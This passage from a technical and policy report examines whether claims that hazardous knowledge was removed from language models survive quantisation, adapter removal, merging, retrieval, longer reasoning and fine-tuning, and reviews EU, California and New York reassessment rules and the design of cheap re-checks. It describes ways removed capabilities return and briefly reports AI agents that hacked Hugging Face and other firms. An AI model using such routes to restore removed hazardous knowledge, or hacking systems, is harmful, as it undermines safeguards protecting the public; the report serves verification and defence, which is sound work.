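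| Gradient ascent, plus training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, plus matching old outputs on text to keep | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, plus training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, plus matching old outputs on text to keep | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The model that never trained on the novels is the closest equivalent here to a filtered model. It had no knowledge of them to recover, and rounding slightly lowered its score. AWQ and GPTQ, two more elaborate rounding methods, use sample text to reduce rounding errors. On the news articles, they restored about as much forgotten knowledge as simple rounding did.

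Small training steps probably don't fully explain why 4-bit rounding reverses unlearning. The original models learned the novels by fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning. Yet rounding preserved most of what the models learned while reversing most of the unlearning.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, suggest that unlearning works only while the weights stay very close to their new values. If rounding shifts the weights by d, the unlearning loss changes by approximately

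g · d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient and H the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. Wang and colleagues found that the loss for forgetting curved much more sharply than the loss for retained knowledge. The same rounding error would therefore damage the forgetting more than it damaged the rest of the model.

### Hazardous knowledge may behave differently

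Later tests on WMDP found almost no recovery at 4 bits. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 28 per cent after unlearning with NPO, both at full precision and at 4 bits. After unlearning with RMU, it scored 27 per cent at full precision and 26 per cent at 4 bits. The same study did reproduce the failure on the Harry Potter novels, where the NPO model's score on questions about the forgotten text rose from 2.10 to 30.30 at 4 bits.

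*RepSelect* (2026) also found that rounding had little effect on the biology part of WMDP. After the paper's own unlearning method, rounding raised the probability of correct answers by at most 0.1 points. For all the unlearning methods tested, rounding was no stronger an attack than fine-tuning on related documents.

The contrast suggests that rounding is a serious threat to the removal of particular texts and a smaller one to the removal of hazardous knowledge. The reason is unclear, but it may be that the models in MUSE learned the texts in a short fine-tune, whereas hazardous knowledge comes from documents scattered through pretraining. WMDP's multiple-choice questions might also miss knowledge that would show up in a written answer.

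A low score after compression can also mean that rounding has damaged the model. In the benchmark study, compressing a model that had unlearned the novels with RMU lowered its score on the forgotten text from 24.44 to 8.16, but also lowered its score on text it was meant to keep from 59.55 to 25.84. In Zhang and colleagues' test of RMU, the unlearned model could answer nothing about the text it was meant to keep, but rounding brought back both that knowledge and the forgotten passages. A verifier therefore needs to test general ability as well as the hazardous capability.

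The compression method matters as well as the number of bits. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) applied RMU and 4-bit rounding in both orders. The order changed WMDP accuracy by 18 points with GPTQ but by only one point with AWQ. The paper generally recommends unlearning before compression, because unlearning is often harder after compression.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make unlearning survive rounding:

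- Zhang and colleagues use a larger learning rate but change only the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text. With one method, this cut the 4-bit score for continuing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. The score on knowledge to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.
- Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, train adapters at a higher learning rate and add them to the main weights before rounding. The larger changes are more likely to cross a rounding boundary.
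- Wang and colleagues imitate rounding during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget despite it. On the news articles, this lowered one method's 4-bit score on forgotten knowledge from 50.9 to 33.0. With AWQ the score was 36.9, still well above the 27.1 that the original unlearning achieved at full precision.

These remedies were designed around novels, news and invented authors, so a developer who relies on one for a removal claim should test it on the hazardous subject.

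### Adapters that hold the removal

Some methods leave the original weights alone and store the unlearning in an adapter. *BLADE* (2026) computes each adapted weight matrix as

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are two much smaller trained matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α scales the change. In a model with 7 billion weights, the adapter adds only about 0.2 per cent as many. Switching it off restores W₀ exactly, which the paper presents as a convenience for developers who need to reverse a change. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a different adapter with the same property.

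A removal claim is weaker when the removal depends on a separate adapter, because anyone who downloads the original weights can leave the adapter out and recover the knowledge without training. If the developer merges the adapter into the main weights and releases only the result, nobody can simply switch it off, though the knowledge can still return in other ways.

An extra adapter can also restore what a developer removed. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested this on image generators that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh. The researchers kept the erased models' weights fixed and trained new adapters for 100 steps on 2,000 Van Gogh-style images. Before this training, 99 per cent of one model's images lacked the style, but afterwards all of them showed it. For another model, 72.5 per cent of images still lacked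 the style after training. Once someone has trained such an adapter, other users can load it without doing any training themselves.

### Merging with a model that still has the knowledge

Model merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them. Developers do this to combine skills or to recover a skill that fine-tuning has weakened. If W₀ holds the original weights and unlearning adds a change U, merging the unlearned model with the original gives

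(1 − λ)(W₀ + U) + λW₀ = W₀ + (1 − λ)U

where λ is the original model's share. An equal average therefore keeps half of the unlearning change. It needn't restore half of the knowledge, because a model's behaviour doesn't vary in proportion to its weights.

No one appears to have published an experiment that merges a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge with its original. The closest evidence concerns other abilities. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of the same name, says that merging a specialised model with its original base can recover much of a lost capability while keeping the new one. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) found a harsher trade-off in Goedel Prover, a model that was specialised in writing computer-checked proofs and had largely stopped using tools. Giving the base model a larger share of the merge steadily restored tool use but made the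 merged model worse at proofs.

*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) offers a closer parallel, in models that process both images and text. Its method stores each unlearning request in a separate adapter and then merges the adapters. Leaving out one adapter clearly restored the knowledge it had suppressed.

Merging shouldn't create hazardous knowledge that neither model had. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged a Qwen base model with its instruction-trained version in different proportions, and WMDP scores stayed between 60 and 62 per cent. Neither model had undergone capability removal, so this result doesn't show what happens when one of the merged models has.

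A filtered model may be safer in a merge than an unlearned one. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that merging image models preserves knowledge they share but quickly weakens knowledge that only one of them has. An unlearned model may still share most of the suppressed knowledge with its original, while a filtered model has none of it. Simple averaging also works poorly on models trained separately from scratch. The more likely risk for a filtered model is a merge with one of its descendants that someone has retrained on the removed subject.

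### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it is given even if it didn't already know it. This is why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book test, in which O'Brien and colleagues gave them the paper abstracts containing the answers. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the questions. They instructed it to write ones that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

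Filtering had removed hazardous facts, but the models could still understand text about them. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. Combining the two methods therefore protected models with or without the abstracts. No defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

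The open-book test was easy by design. Finding an answer in one abstract is much simpler than assembling a working method from many papers, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model with a search engine could help build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues add that a search tool may give attackers little extra help, since they could search without the model. That argument is about how much risk the system adds, and a developer who said the system could not answer such questions would still be wrong.

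O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage when customers can reach a model only through an API, because the developer could keep hazardous material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone else would use the same weights without the documents.

### Longer contexts and more reasoning

Web search lets a system fetch facts that its weights lack, but the context length limits how much of that material the model can use at once. If a scientific paper takes 10,000 tokens, a model with an 8,000-token context can't fit a whole paper, while one with a million-token context can fit about a hundred and might combine a method from one paper with a measurement from another.

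More reasoning time adds no outside facts, but it lets the model break a problem into steps, draw conclusions from general knowledge and correct mistakes. It is unlikely to help the model find the result of an obscure experiment it has never read about, but it may help with anything that follows from ordinary biology.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰). A tool that lets the model detect each mistake and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, raises the success rate to 96 per cent for each step and about 66 per cent for the whole task, without changing the model's knowledge.

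*Deep Ignorance* doesn't show how much a filtered model would gain from long reasoning or a sequence of tool calls, so a verifier would have to measure this gain on the system the developer plans to deploy.

### What the model knows and what the system can do

A removal claim can mean that a model's weights don't contain certain knowledge, or that a deployed system (the model plus its tools, documents, settings and filters) can't perform a certain task. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

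A filtered model may lack knowledge of virology but still answer the questions if it is connected to a library of virology papers. A model can also fail the questions while its weights still hold the knowledge, if the developer suppresses that knowledge only while the model runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters hidden states during use and leaves the weights unchanged. The method lowered a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, slightly below the 28.20 per cent that RMU reached. A verifier could fairly report that the system failed the questions, but anyone who ran the same weights without the extra code would get the original model back.

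| Change | Claim about the model's knowledge | Claim about the system's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits | In doubt until retested | In doubt until retested |
| Rounding a filtered model to 4 bits | Probably still holds | Probably still holds |
| Removing an unlearning adapter | Fails | Likely to fail |
| Merging with a related model that has the knowledge | In doubt until retested | In doubt until retested |
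| Switching off suppression that works only at run time | Was false from the start | Likely to fail |
| Adding web search or hazardous documents | Still holds | May fail |
| Allowing a longer context | Still holds | May fail if users can supply documents |
| Allowing more reasoning time | Still holds, unless the new answers reveal knowledge the first test missed | May fail |

In the hypothetical case, the developer filtered the original training data, so the March model should have no suppressed knowledge that rounding to 4 bits could restore. The verifier can check this with little effort by running the March tests on the 4-bit version, including the elicitation attempts and a general test for damage. If the results match, the finding about the model's knowledge extends to the 4-bit version.

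The March tests used no tools or retrieval, so they don't support claims about a system that has them. For a product behind an API, the developer could ask the verifier to test the exact combination of tools and settings that customers will use. People who download the 4-bit version can connect it to any search engine or collection of papers, so the developer can't promise what those systems will be unable to do.

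## Which changes trigger a new assessment under current rules

The EU and California already have rules on when a developer must assess or report on an AI model again after changing it. New York's rules take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers wrote all of them to address the broad risks of large models, without removal claims in mind. They still matter to a verifier because they affect which changes a developer must examine and disclose.

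### The EU treats a developer's updates as one model

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and put it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

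As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

The Commission defines a model broadly because it acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to distinguish one model from another. A model begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities, and anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Under EU law, an update, a medical version and a 4-bit copy from the same provider are therefore all one model. A new pretraining run starts a new model.

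The provider must still keep the model's documentation current throughout the model's life and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk, including after updates. In law, "model" covers much more than the specific version a verifier tests, so a verdict that gives only the model's name could appear to cover versions that nobody tested.

Under the guidelines, a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations in training can still argue that the model lacks capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again after any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. This is close to a re-verification trigger for a missing capability. However, the procedure concerns a model's overall capability, so a provider couldn't use it just to show that a very capable model lacks virology knowledge.

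### One third of the original compute

A different rule applies when someone other than the original provider, such as a hospital, modifies the model. Under the guidelines, this downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

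If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A modifier who crosses the limit usually has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original poses systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models.

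The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including fine-tuning that restores removed knowledge. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, a regulator could argue that a short fine-tune significantly changed a model's systemic risk by restoring its ability to help with biological weapons. The European Commission's question-and-answer page makes that argument harder, because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A hospital that read this page would reasonably conclude that it did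 not have a provider's duties.

The rules for counting compute also affect successor models. To determine whether a model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a provider must count the compute used to generate any private synthetic data, including discarded samples. For a merged model, it must count the compute used to train every component model. But it can leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher. A student model can therefore stay below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it and had every capability the developer claims to have removed.

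### Conditions written into the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which covers model versions more closely than the Commission's guidelines do. Under its glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. In a comparison between models, it means a single version.

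Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run light evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to answer, or what the model can act on. They must also carry out a full assessment before release and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 are met, but they needn't repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

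The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe the versions on the market, how their risks and safeguards differ, and the system prompt. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain why the risk is acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

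This list is the most natural place in current rules to record when a removal claim expires. A developer that filtered the training data could list further training on any text the filter would have rejected. If the developer used unlearning instead, the list would have to include almost any further training, because training on harmless text can restore the removed knowledge.

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples are

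- one of the listed conditions coming true,
- a material change in what the model can or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more compute for each answer,
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems,
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate or out of date.

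If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer has to finish the full assessment before releasing the changed version. The rule is strong as written, and the examples cover most of the ways removed knowledge can return. The last example could apply even to an unchanged model, if researchers found a better way to draw out suppressed knowledge.

The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" is the weak point, because a developer who fine-tunes a model without checking for hazardous biology knowledge may have no grounds to think it has returned. The light evaluations should reduce this risk, but the developer chooses both the tests and the trigger points. For unlearned models, the published fine-tuning experiments arguably provide the grounds already, because they leave a developer little reason to assume that the removal has lasted.

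The Code also sets a time limit. A signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

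The first exception is awkward for removal claims because it depends on the developer knowing whether the capabilities have changed. Without a new test, the developer knows only that it didn't intend to change them.

The Code also lists data filtering as the first example of a safety mitigation in Measure 5.1. Mitigations must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, well enough for the way the developer releases the model. The more a developer relies on a mitigation to show that the risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. A signatory whose safety argument rested mainly on a removal claim would therefore have to test the claim by retraining the model, especially if it planned to publish the weights.

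### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer use one model's assessment to reduce the work of assessing another, if the first model qualifies as a "safe reference model". Usually this means that it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and that the AI Office has its report, though models released before the Code came out can also qualify. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety.

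A second model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error;
- the developer knows of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

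A qualifying model does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

For a removal claim, the benchmark condition would accept many models that can easily regain the hazardous knowledge. An unlearned model can match a filtered one on a multiple-choice test yet recover the knowledge far sooner under fine-tuning. Small benchmarks are also too noisy to show that two models lack the knowledge to the same degree. The condition on known differences offers more protection. A developer who replaced filtering with unlearning, or added an unfiltered teacher model, would know that the knowledge had been kept out differently, and on a fair reading that should rule out the shortcut.

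### Enforcement since August 2026

For their first year, the duties on general-purpose models applied without penalties. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. Under the 2025 guidelines, it can now

- demand information from a provider,
- evaluate a model itself,
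- require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market, and
- impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the rules. Providers that don't follow the Code have to show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information, including requests about modifications made during a model's life.

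The power to evaluate models matters most for removal claims, because the Commission could use it to repeat a test after an update without relying on the developer's judgement that nothing important had changed. It is unlikely to do so routinely. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

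The first formal cases may concern hacking by AI agents rather than model changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December over AI agents that hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments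 in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Each company can set a test that suits its own models, so two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions without either breaking the law.

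No outside auditor has to review these decisions. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

The law's ban on false statements may be more useful to a verifier. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer might break this rule by continuing to cite an old verdict after an update restored the capability. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so much would depend on whether the developer knew, or should have known, that the update could affect the verdict. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

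New York's RAISE Act will add little new. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law and capped penalties at the same 1 million dollars, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Like California's law, it applies to developers of frontier models, and it imposes no obligations on them until 1 January 2027.

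### Triggers that developers set for themselves

Leading developers had set their own triggers before these laws existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

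OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied.

Companies revise these documents often, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the versions described here. A verifier therefore has to find the version in force when a model changed. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish their criteria, so the current text should be available.

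Triggers based on a fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute suit a developer who wants to know when a new model might first cross a danger threshold. They are too coarse to protect a removal claim, because a model can regain knowledge of one hazardous subject while its general ability hardly changes. OpenAI's trigger is better suited to removal claims, because publishing the weights or opening a fine-tuning service lets other people attempt the retraining that restores removed knowledge.

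### How little compute recovery takes

The EU's one-third limit is precise enough to compare with the experiments on recovery. Pretraining the largest protein model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues, with 3 billion weights, took about

6 × weights × tokens ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

so one third would be 1.9 × 10²¹. Recovering the prediction of viral proteins took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 0.25 to 0.42 per cent of the original training. Someone could restore the removed ability with roughly 80 to 135 times less compute than the limit.

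The share rose with model size. By the same method, the version with 150 million weights needed 0.10 to 0.15 per cent of its original training. But even the largest model's share would have to grow about eightyfold to reach one third.

The comparison is only an illustration, because the limit applies to general-purpose models, not protein models. But the result is similar for language models. The longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used 305 million tokens. A model the size of theirs would need about 2.4 trillion training tokens to pass 10²³ operations and meet the general-purpose test. One third of that is 800 billion tokens, about 2,600 times as many as the attack used. The gap is even wider for unlearned models.

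A lower limit wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of 0.1 per cent would catch the recovery of the large protein model but still miss the attack on the filtered language models, which would amount to about 0.013 per cent of training on 2.4 trillion tokens. It would also cover many harmless modifications. Some changes that restore unlearned knowledge, such as removing an adapter, involve no training.

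### Compute, capability, data and time as triggers

Compute triggers have the advantage of using a single number, which combines the size of the model and the amount of training data. The Commission considers this number reasonably easy to estimate and accepts estimates within 30 per cent. A developer can usually work it out before training starts, and an auditor can compare it with records of chip use. A high threshold also exempts the many small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes and couldn't afford a full safety assessment.

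These are good reasons to use compute to decide who should carry a provider's legal duties, which is the purpose of the one-third rule. Large modifications often change a model in ways its original developer couldn't predict. But the rule doesn't show that smaller modifications leave a particular capability unchanged, and the experiments show that smaller modifications may not leave a removed capability unchanged.

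Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), propose combining a compute limit with a second test, "consequence scanning", which is a structured look at whether the modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. They also want duties to grow with both the extent of the modification and the likely harm. Under such a test, a hospital that trained a filtered model on a few chapters about dangerous viruses might need a new assessment even if it used very little compute.

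Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a model from low to high, with retrieval near the bottom and fine-tuning and distillation at the top. The ranking is sensible for judging how much a modifier has contributed to a model's behaviour. It would mislead someone judging a removal claim, because retrieval can give a filtered model the missing facts, while fine-tuning on everyday text may restore none of them.

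They also suggest that the original provider test the base model in general conditions and that the modifier test the adapted model in its intended setting. Keeping the base model lets both sides, and any verifier, check whether a problem existed before the modification.

Under a capability trigger, a model needs a new assessment when it gets better at something dangerous. This ties reassessment directly to the risk, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs a new assessment, and a weak test will miss suppressed knowledge that a little more training would bring out. The first test therefore has to be practical to run after every change and sensitive enough to detect that knowledge.

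Data triggers can show that a new assessment is needed without first testing the updated model. The developer runs its original filter over every new dataset before training and orders a full assessment if the filter flags more than an agreed amount. This suits filtered models better than unlearned ones, because unlearned models can relearn the removed capability from benign text that the filter wouldn't flag. The filter can also miss hazardous passages, and the trigger depends on the developer's honesty unless an outsider can inspect the data.

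A time limit is the easiest trigger to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a change was significant. It can catch changes that the developer failed to report, and it gives the verifier a reason to return when better tests appear. But if it is the only trigger, a developer who updates a model a week after a six-monthly check could leave the new version untested for nearly six months.

The method of removal seems a better starting point than the size of the change for deciding when to reassess a removal claim. If the capability was removed by unlearning, any further training should invalidate the earlier result until someone has tested the new version. If it was removed by filtering the training data, the result could remain valid after further training on data that passes the filter, as long as the developer checks that data and the result expires after a set time in case the filter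 missed something. No current rule makes this distinction, though a signatory of the EU's Code could write it into the conditions it lists under Measure 7.2.

### The March model's four descendants

Most of these rules would not apply to the March model at its actual size. With 7 billion weights, it would need about 2.4 trillion training tokens to meet the EU's general-purpose test. That is plausible, and its developer would then have to provide the ordinary documentation. The model would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 2,400 trillion to count as a frontier model in California. California's rules on model releases therefore wouldn't apply, and the EU's safety duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk for other reasons.

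Removal claims can matter even for small models. Most of the studies behind these claims used models too small for the safety rules to cover, and anyone can easily retrain a small model with open weights.

Suppose instead that the March model was much larger and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its developer has signed the EU's Code and earns more than 500 million dollars a year, and the same four models followed it.

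| Model | EU guidelines | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Same model, so documentation and risk assessment continue | Full assessment before release if the change materially undermines the safety justification | New report if the developer considers the change substantial |
| Medical fine-tune by the developer | Same model | As for the silent update; further training is a named example | As for the silent update |
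| 4-bit version | Same model | Must appear in the Model Report; full assessment only if the justification is undermined | As for the silent update |
| Successor | New model if it had its own large pretraining run | Full assessment before release, with possible reductions if it is "similarly safe or safer" | New report, with summaries of risk assessments |

In the first three cases, the outcome depends largely on how the developer judges the change. A developer that believed the medical fine-tune had no effect on hazardous biology could release it after a light automated test, or after no new test if it hadn't chosen fine-tuning as a trigger point. If a hospital did the fine-tuning instead, it would become a provider only if it used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on an ordinary set of clinical notes would use far less.

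People can also download the 4-bit version and fine-tune it themselves. If the developer had previously offered the model only through an API, this would be a material change in how people can use it. The developer would find it hard to argue, without tests against fine-tuning attacks, that the old justification still held.

The unfiltered second teacher should prevent the developer from using the March model as a safe reference for the successor, because it is a known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. A low benchmark score wouldn't remove that difference.

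Even a full assessment under the Code wouldn't necessarily repeat the March tests. Independent evaluators would normally take part, but the developer could keep any earlier result it considered still appropriate, which might include the March verdict. Reusing the verdict is harder if the verifier states in it which changes invalidate it. For the March model, these would include any replacement of the tested weights, any training on text that the original filter would reject, and the use of any teacher model that had the removed knowledge. A contract could then require the developer to tell the verifier about each such change, which none of these rules guarantees.

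## How to design a re-check that is cheap enough to repeat

Repeating the whole March verification for every new release would soon become too expensive. In September, Fortune (2026) counted four releases of Google's cheaper Flash models in 106 days. By November, Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026).

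Careful testing takes longer than that. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of serious risks. At that minimum, four evaluations run one after another would take 80 business days, but seven weeks contain only 35.

Expert review is slow too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six people spent about four person-months in total examining Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Reviewing four models that thoroughly in seven weeks would take about ten people working full time, although a repeat review should go faster because much of the argument would carry over.

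Each release can also run at several settings. Artificial Analysis found that Neon, which has four effort levels, scored 33.4 per cent on one visual test at the second-highest level but 28.0 per cent at the highest. A verifier therefore can't save time by testing only the highest setting, because that may understate what the model can do.

### Four steps from an update to a decision

To keep re-checks cheap, the verifier prepares for them during the original test. The verifier saves the questions, the settings and the model's answer to each question, and either keeps the tested weights or arranges for someone else to hold them. The verifier also sets the limits for later scores in advance, because anyone who set them afterwards could choose limits that the new version happened to pass.

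When the developer changes the model, the check has four steps:

1. Classify the change. The developer describes what it did, and the verifier decides how much testing to start with.
2. Run a short comparison. The new version answers the same questions as the March model, under the same settings, and takes a brief test of general ability to show whether the change has damaged it.
3. Escalate if the score crosses a limit. Experts set the model realistic tasks, and the verifier fine-tunes a copy to see whether removed knowledge returns.
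4. Suspend the verdict for the new version until the deeper tests are finished.

A suspension means that the developer can't cite the March verdict for the new version, not that the knowledge has returned. The verdict still covers the March weights, so the developer can keep offering that model in the meantime. If the deeper tests run late, the suspension should continue, because otherwise a developer could benefit from delaying them.

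The starting point depends on how the developer removed the knowledge as well as on the change itself.

| Change | Where the re-check starts |
|---|---|
| New system prompt, no new tools | Short comparison |
| Rounding a filtered model to fewer bits | Short comparison |
| Fine-tuning a filtered model on text that passes the original filter | Short comparison |
| Any change to the weights of an unlearned model | Short comparison and fine-tuning test |
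| Fine-tuning a filtered model on text the filter flags | Expert tasks and fine-tuning test |
| Merging with a model that has the knowledge | Expert tasks and fine-tuning test |
| New tools or document search | Expert tasks on the whole system |
| Newly pretrained successor | Full verification |

The 4-bit version of the March model would start with the short comparison, and the March model's successor would need full verification. The medical version could fall into one of two rows, depending on what the filter finds in the textbooks. Nobody can classify the silent update until the developer explains it, so its verdict should stay suspended.

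Some versions should get the deeper tests even if they pass the short comparison. Otherwise, weaknesses in the short test would go unnoticed, and a developer could train a model to do badly on that test alone. The verifier could pick these versions at random and also schedule deeper tests at regular intervals. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) likewise calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when people identify possible new risks.

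### What 1,273 questions can detect

Running WMDP's 1,273 biology questions costs less than a dollar at Neon's price of 3 dollars per million input tokens, if each question takes 200 tokens and the model replies with one letter. Interpreting small changes in the score is harder, because they may be due to chance.

Suppose the March model gets 26 per cent right. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

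√(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,273) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. When the verifier compares two models and treats their scores as independent, both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, about 1.74 points.

The verifier cares only about rises, and might accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. That puts the limit at 1.645 × 1.74, or 2.9 points. A model whose true score had risen by exactly 2.9 points would cross the limit only half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection (the test's "power"), the true rise has to be

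(1.645 + 0.842) × 1.74 ≈ 4.3 points

The same calculation for other numbers of questions gives:

| Questions | Standard error of one score (points) | Rise detected 80 per cent of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 15.4 |
| 868, the stricter set by O'Brien and colleagues | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,273 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 23,800 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A rise of 4.3 points is about 55 more correct answers. The Llama model that Che and colleagues tested scored 70 per cent on these questions before unlearning, 44 points above the March model in this example. The short comparison would easily catch a full recovery, and usually one that closed a tenth of that gap. It can't rule out smaller gains, which might include the questions that matter most to a weapon-maker.

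### Asking both models the same questions

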